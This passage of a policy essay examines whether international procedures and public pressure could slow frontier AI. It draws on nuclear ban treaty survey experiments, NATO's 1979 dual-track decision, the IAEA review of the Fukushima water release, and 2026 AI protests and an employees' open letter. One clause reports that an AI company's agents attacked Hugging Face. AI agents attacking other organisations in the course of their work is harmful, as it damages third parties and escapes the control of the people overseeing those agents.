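Governments can also campaign against international rules. In 2017 most of the world's countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the United States has tried to discredit it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested this rhetoric on 1,219 Americans. Some respondents read one of three official arguments against the treaty: that the country needed nuclear weapons for protection, that the ban would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that nobody could properly verify or enforce it. Others learned of opposition within a social group, and a control group read no criticism.

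Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and found no errors that affected the conclusions. The first column of figures below gives their estimates, and the second gives approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Message against the treaty | Change in support for joining (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
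|---|---|---|
| Weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −28 to −10 |
| Need for nuclear protection | −17.0 | −26 to −8 |
| Opposition within a social group | −10.4 | −19 to −2 |
| Harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −17 to 0 |

In the control group, about 58% of men and 72% of women supported joining the treaty. Among those who read a short message saying the treaty was weakly verified and enforced, about 41% of men and 50% of women did. None of the messages much changed respondents' views of nuclear weapons themselves.

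The argument about weak enforcement worked best on Democrats, and the argument about protection worked best on Republicans. Daarstad and colleagues report that the argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty made men more favourable to the ban, but the difference was only 2.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

An American government that opposed an AI treaty could argue that nobody can verify what Chinese data centres are doing, and that the United States needs the best models to defend itself. These are the two strongest arguments against a treaty. Supporters could answer the first with a good inspection plan, which gives them a political reason to work on verification as well as a technical one.

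### What surveys can say about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about an international AI agreement, or an international body's verdict on a model, changes people's support for delaying a model. The closest experiment is in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), where Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People might therefore be less eager to race if they could see rivals keeping an agreement, but Horowitz did not test this.

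Polls show that international rules on AI are popular. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup reported that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development.

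Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried. They measure attitudes but don't show whether an institution caused or could change them. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster that there should be rules. The nuclear ban was popular too until respondents read an argument against it, and any real proposal to limit AI training would face many such arguments.

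### From a survey to a changed plan

In an experiment everyone in the treated group hears the message, and usually answers the question a moment later. Outside it most people never hear the message, and those who do may forget it. Suppose that an international panel's warning moves the people who hear it by ten points, but reaches only one adult in five:

0.2 × 10 = 2 points

If public support for delaying a model rose from 55% to 57%, a government that had already ignored the majority would have little reason to start listening. A two-point change matters more when opinion is close to evenly divided and a vote is near.

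Policy can depart far from public opinion, as it did in Turkey. In 2017 about four in five respondents wanted no more refugees, but President Erdoğan's government went on admitting them. His policy became more restrictive around 2019, when a recession was deepening, public anger was losing his party votes, and the party had lost the election for mayor of Istanbul.

Voters do not elect company executives, so their influence is indirect. They might persuade a legislature to restrict a model, but this could easily take longer than the few months between models. They could also stop buying the product, although most customers probably know nothing about a training run still under way. Employees and large customers are better placed to change a release date, and national opinion polls reveal little about what either group thinks.

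Officials may respond to international approval more than the public does. In a survey experiment, American foreign policy professionals reacted more strongly to multilateral approval than ordinary Americans did, and professionals who had made foreign policy decisions themselves valued it especially highly. If the same is true for AI, a critical report from an international panel might have more effect by persuading a few dozen officials than by moving national opinion.

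## Opposition movements and international procedures: missiles in Europe, Fukushima and AI

Governments and companies have more reason to change their plans when people organise than when they only answer survey questions. Organised opponents have sometimes had a real international procedure to use or to fight. In the dispute over American nuclear missiles in Europe, it was an offer of talks, and at Fukushima it was a review by outside experts. Opponents of frontier AI have no comparable procedure, and many are now asking for a treaty.

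### Missiles and an offer of talks

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several nuclear warheads that could reach Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to respond by deploying 572 missiles, of which 108 were Pershing IIs and 464 were cruise missiles (NATO, 1979). At the same meeting they backed an American offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. They also promised to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe and to set up a high-level group for the allies to follow the talks.

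The ministers were vague about what would stop the deployment. They promised only to examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". A later summary, NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), goes further by describing the talks as an effort "to obviate the need for such deployments". German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* gives a firmer condition, that the missiles would arrive from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then. Supporters could therefore say that deployment would go ahead unless the talks succeeded, and opponents could argue for holding it back as long as success was still possible.

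About 400,000 people marched against the missiles in Amsterdam in November 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague in October 1983. Many thought the missiles made nuclear war in Europe more likely and would have opposed them whatever happened in the talks, so the offer did little to calm the marchers.

The offer mattered more to moderate opponents, because they could demand more time for negotiation without rejecting NATO. The talks began on 30 November 1981, according to iiab.live's *NATO Double-Track Decision*. The following summer the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart privately sketched a compromise that would have given up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it, and once the compromise became public, opponents could argue that Washington had not tried hard enough. In November 1983 West Germany's Social Democrats voted overwhelmingly against deployment, although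 their former chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had championed the 1979 decision.

The offer probably also reassured some voters, since governments could present the missiles as something to bargain with. Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats supported deployment and won the West German election of March 1983, though the economy was at least as important to voters. The West German parliament approved the missiles that November, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

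Deployment in Britain and West Germany began in 1983, as NATO had planned. Neither the talks nor the protests seem to have delayed it there.

The Netherlands is the main exception. It was due to take 48 of the cruise missiles, about 8% of the total, but postponed its decision in 1979 and again later. In June 1984 its government said it would refuse the missiles if the Soviet Union had not increased its number of SS-20s by 1 November 1985, but the Soviet Union added more. Opponents collected about 3.75 million signatures against deployment, but the government approved it, with the missiles due by 1988. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty, which eliminated this class of missiles, and the Dutch ones never arrived.

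Dutch opposition delayed the missiles, and the talks between the superpowers gave a divided government a respectable reason to extend the delay. The delay became permanent only because the superpowers reached an agreement in the meantime. Without that agreement, the missiles would probably have arrived a few years late.

### Who brought about the 1987 treaty

Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, argues that public pressure pushed Western governments towards the "zero option", which Reagan proposed in November 1981. Under this plan, the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of Reagan's officials liked the plan because they expected Moscow to refuse, but it later made a good basis for a treaty.

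Others credit the decision to deploy. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* argues that the Soviet leadership could not give up its missiles or win a technological race, and describes the 1979 decision as the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. The historian Jeffrey Herf stresses the resolve of the West German politicians who accepted the missiles despite the protests. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen gives more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's new ideas about security, some of which came from Western peace researchers and Social Democrats.

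The American missiles were arriving under Gorbachev's two predecessors, who made no such deal, so deployment alone cannot explain the treaty. But Gorbachev would have had less reason to scrap the SS-20s if he had got nothing in return. The protesters failed to stop the missiles in 1983, but they may have influenced what Reagan offered and what Gorbachev would accept.

Governments could destroy the missiles four years after deploying them, but a developer cannot recall an AI model that people have downloaded. Negotiating during deployment is therefore riskier for open models than it was for missiles.

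### The Fukushima water release

Since the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, contact with the melted fuel has made water there radioactive. The operator, TEPCO, filters the water and stores it in more than a thousand tanks. The filters remove most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided that TEPCO should dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific, starting in about two years.

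Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, to review the plan. The agency could not forbid the release, but the government said it would wait for the agency's report, so the review could have caused a delay.

| Date | Construction and Japanese approval | International review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Government decides on release in about two years | |
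| July 2021 | | Japan and the agency agree on the terms |
| July 2022 | Japan's nuclear regulator approves the plan | |
| August 2022 | TEPCO starts building an undersea tunnel | |
| 26 June 2023 | TEPCO finishes construction | |
| 4 July 2023 | | Agency publishes its main report |
| 7 July 2023 | Regulator certifies the equipment | |
| 24 August 2023 | Release begins | Agency staff monitor it on site |

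The release began about four months later than the original two-year estimate. Construction accounts for at least two of those months, because TEPCO did not finish the tunnel and other equipment until 26 June. The agency published its report on 4 July, but TEPCO still needed the Japanese regulator's certificate, which arrived on 7 July. The agency's review therefore added no delay up to that date, unless it had slowed the earlier work.

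Another 48 days passed before the release. The government spent some of that time talking to fishing groups and foreign governments, and it might have done so even without a review. So the review delayed the release by 48 days at most, and quite possibly not at all. It did affect the plan's content, because TEPCO revised its assessment of radiation risks after comments from the agency and the regulator.

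The agency concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that its radiological effect on people and the environment would be negligible. Its head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the release was Japan's decision and that the report was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of it. Governments that supported the release often cited the report as if it were an endorsement.

Japanese public opinion moved in favour of the release. In a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in late 2020, 32% were in favour and 55% against. In August 2023, after the report and just before the release, the newspaper found 53% in favour and 41% against. The review may have helped, but the government had also spent more than two years promoting the plan. Some of the change may also reflect a difference in method, since the first poll was by post and the second by telephone. In a Kyodo News poll that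 August, about 82% still called the government's explanation insufficient.

The fishing industry was harder to reassure. In 2015 the government and TEPCO had promised Fukushima's fishing cooperatives not to dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned. When Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met the head of the national fishing federation in August 2023, the federation still opposed the release, although its head said fishers understood the science better than before. Fishers mainly feared that customers would avoid their fish even if it was safe, and a finding about radiation could not remove that fear. The government set up funds worth 80 billion yen to support them.

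Just before the report, Gallup Korea found that nearly eight in ten South Koreans were worried about contamination. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government sent its own inspectors and said it respected the agency's findings, but the main opposition party campaigned against the release, and protesters confronted Grossi when he visited Seoul in July. People who distrusted Yoon or Japan attacked the review as well.

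China had an expert on the agency's task force, but its foreign ministry said the report did not fully reflect the views of all the experts. It also objected that the agency had examined only release into the sea and not other ways to dispose of the water. On the day the release began, China banned all Japanese seafood. A year later it agreed to take part in extra monitoring organised through the agency, and in June 2025 it began to lift the ban. It stopped the imports again that November during a dispute over Taiwan, so its objections were not only about radiation.

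The review seems to have reassured some people with no direct stake in the release, while those with money or national rivalries at stake mostly kept their positions. An international panel that judged an AI model safe from misuse would probably have similar trouble reassuring opponents who feared for their jobs. The agency could compare its measurements with established radiation limits, but a panel on frontier AI would have no equally accepted standard.

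### The AI employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two American nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

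The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to a copy of the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 533 (47%) came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the open letter, so an Anthropic employee risked little by joining them. The signatories were objecting to a race that their own bosses said they could not leave unilaterally. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, likewise stresses that the signatories were asking for preparations and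 not for an immediate change of pace.

Seventy signatories added comments to the list. A few cited particular precedents. For example, Ullas Gargi of Meta called the treaty that protected the ozone layer an inspiring model. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, mentioned that antitrust law hampers coordination among companies, which is a practical reason to involve the government.

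Other commenters worried about how such a scheme might go wrong. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead rather than slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing without enough care could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a sudden one in a crisis. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models might push the most advanced abilities into private systems.

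Most of the commenters treated international rules as something governments still had to create. They were in a weaker position than the Saami Council and its allies, who could oppose the balloon flight by citing texts that Sweden had already accepted.

The letter had no clear effect on any government's plans. The US and China announced an AI dialogue in September, but officials had been moving towards one since the spring, and its published aims do not include building tools to slow development. The Hugging Face attack also makes it hard to tell how much the letter affected companies. Altman said the attack had affected him "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

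Employees may have had more influence through their ordinary work. When OpenAI shelved its newest model in September, it said it was acting on its researchers' safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). These researchers could point to test results and talk directly to the people who set the release date. No public evidence connects their concerns to the letter or to an international body.

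Employees who resign can speak more freely but have less access. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter as an Anthropic employee, left in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* presents his departure as adding to calls within the industry for a slower pace. A single resignation mostly brings publicity, though dozens from one training team might delay a model.

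### From a pledge to a treaty

Street protests against frontier AI have been small. The movement Stop the AI Race brought nearly 200 people, by its founder's count, to a march in San Francisco in March 2026, and about 400 in July. Its only formal demand in July was that every major developer's chief executive promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, according to Financial Express's *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026).

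On 14 November, five days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the movement held protests in about 20 cities and called on the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people protested in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. Clémence Peyrot of the French group Pause IA said that only an agreement between states could stop the AI race, because companies could not be trusted to keep people safe.

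Zack Davis, a former software engineer protesting in San Francisco, told the news agency AFP that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does (Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»: Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο*). The earlier demand dealt with competition between companies, and a treaty would also deal with competition between countries.

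The Shenzhen meeting seems to have helped the AI campaigners by giving them a date and two people to address. NATO's offer of talks had helped opponents of the missiles in a similar way, on a far larger scale. The AI campaigners won no visible concession from the Shenzhen meeting, since Trump rejected global regulation that day.

Not every group made a treaty its main demand. Hundreds of people marched with Pause AI UK in London to demand a pause in advanced AI, and one of them called for international regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices mostly demanded government regulation, public accountability and human control, according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

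Campaigners do use some international texts. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book title appeared on placards in San Francisco, published a draft agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But none of these press accounts describes a protester accusing a company of breaking its Seoul commitments, perhaps because those commitments are too vague for a slogan.

Local opponents of data centres have more direct power because they can take their objections to councils and courts that can refuse or delay a project. They usually object to a site's noise or its use of electricity, water or land. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local resistance helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. A developer that loses a site may have to postpone a training run, but it can often build elsewhere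 or rent chips. These campaigns do not need international rules, and a global agreement on AI would do little to address local concerns such as electricity bills.

### Washington's answer

The Trump administration answers calls for a slowdown mostly by citing competition with China. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, called slowing down "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Trump has called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would benefit China.

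David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, used a Chinese model in the same way in July. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed well, he argued that the United States should win by letting companies innovate without asking permission, while dealing with particular risks separately. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reads this as a reply to Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Under that proposal, objectors, including foreign ones, could have appealed to an authority with the power to stop a release.

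European governments in the early 1980s could tell worried voters that they were negotiating with Moscow. Trump has had a similar opportunity since he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, but he played the agreement down. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September, as The Korea Times reports. Talks with Beijing may look like weakness to voters who mainly fear losing to China, so advertising them could lose him support. This could change if an AI accident frightened enough of those voters.

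The Straits Times describes conflict within the Trump administration between officials who want stronger safety measures and colleagues who fear that regulation would stifle innovation. It calls Trump's June order on AI cybersecurity largely toothless.

Despite their different language, the administration and its opponents both say that the United States should not slow down while China continues. Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest to rejecting this. On 23 September he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development in the United States until safeguards are in place, but he also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. A verified agreement would remove the administration's main argument against a slowdown. Until there is one, the administration can cite China as a reason not to slow down, while giving its opponents little hope of an agreement.

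Other governments have argued the opposite. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global rules for AI posed an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah. American opponents of AI can quote him, but a foreign leader is unlikely to persuade people who resent international rules.

Opposition movements may find more help in Congress, which the Democrats will lead from January 2027. According to Africanews, Anthropic, which has just gone public, is likely to face tougher questions there. A hostile committee could demand documents about training and internal use that no international body can obtain, although it could not stop a training run by itself.
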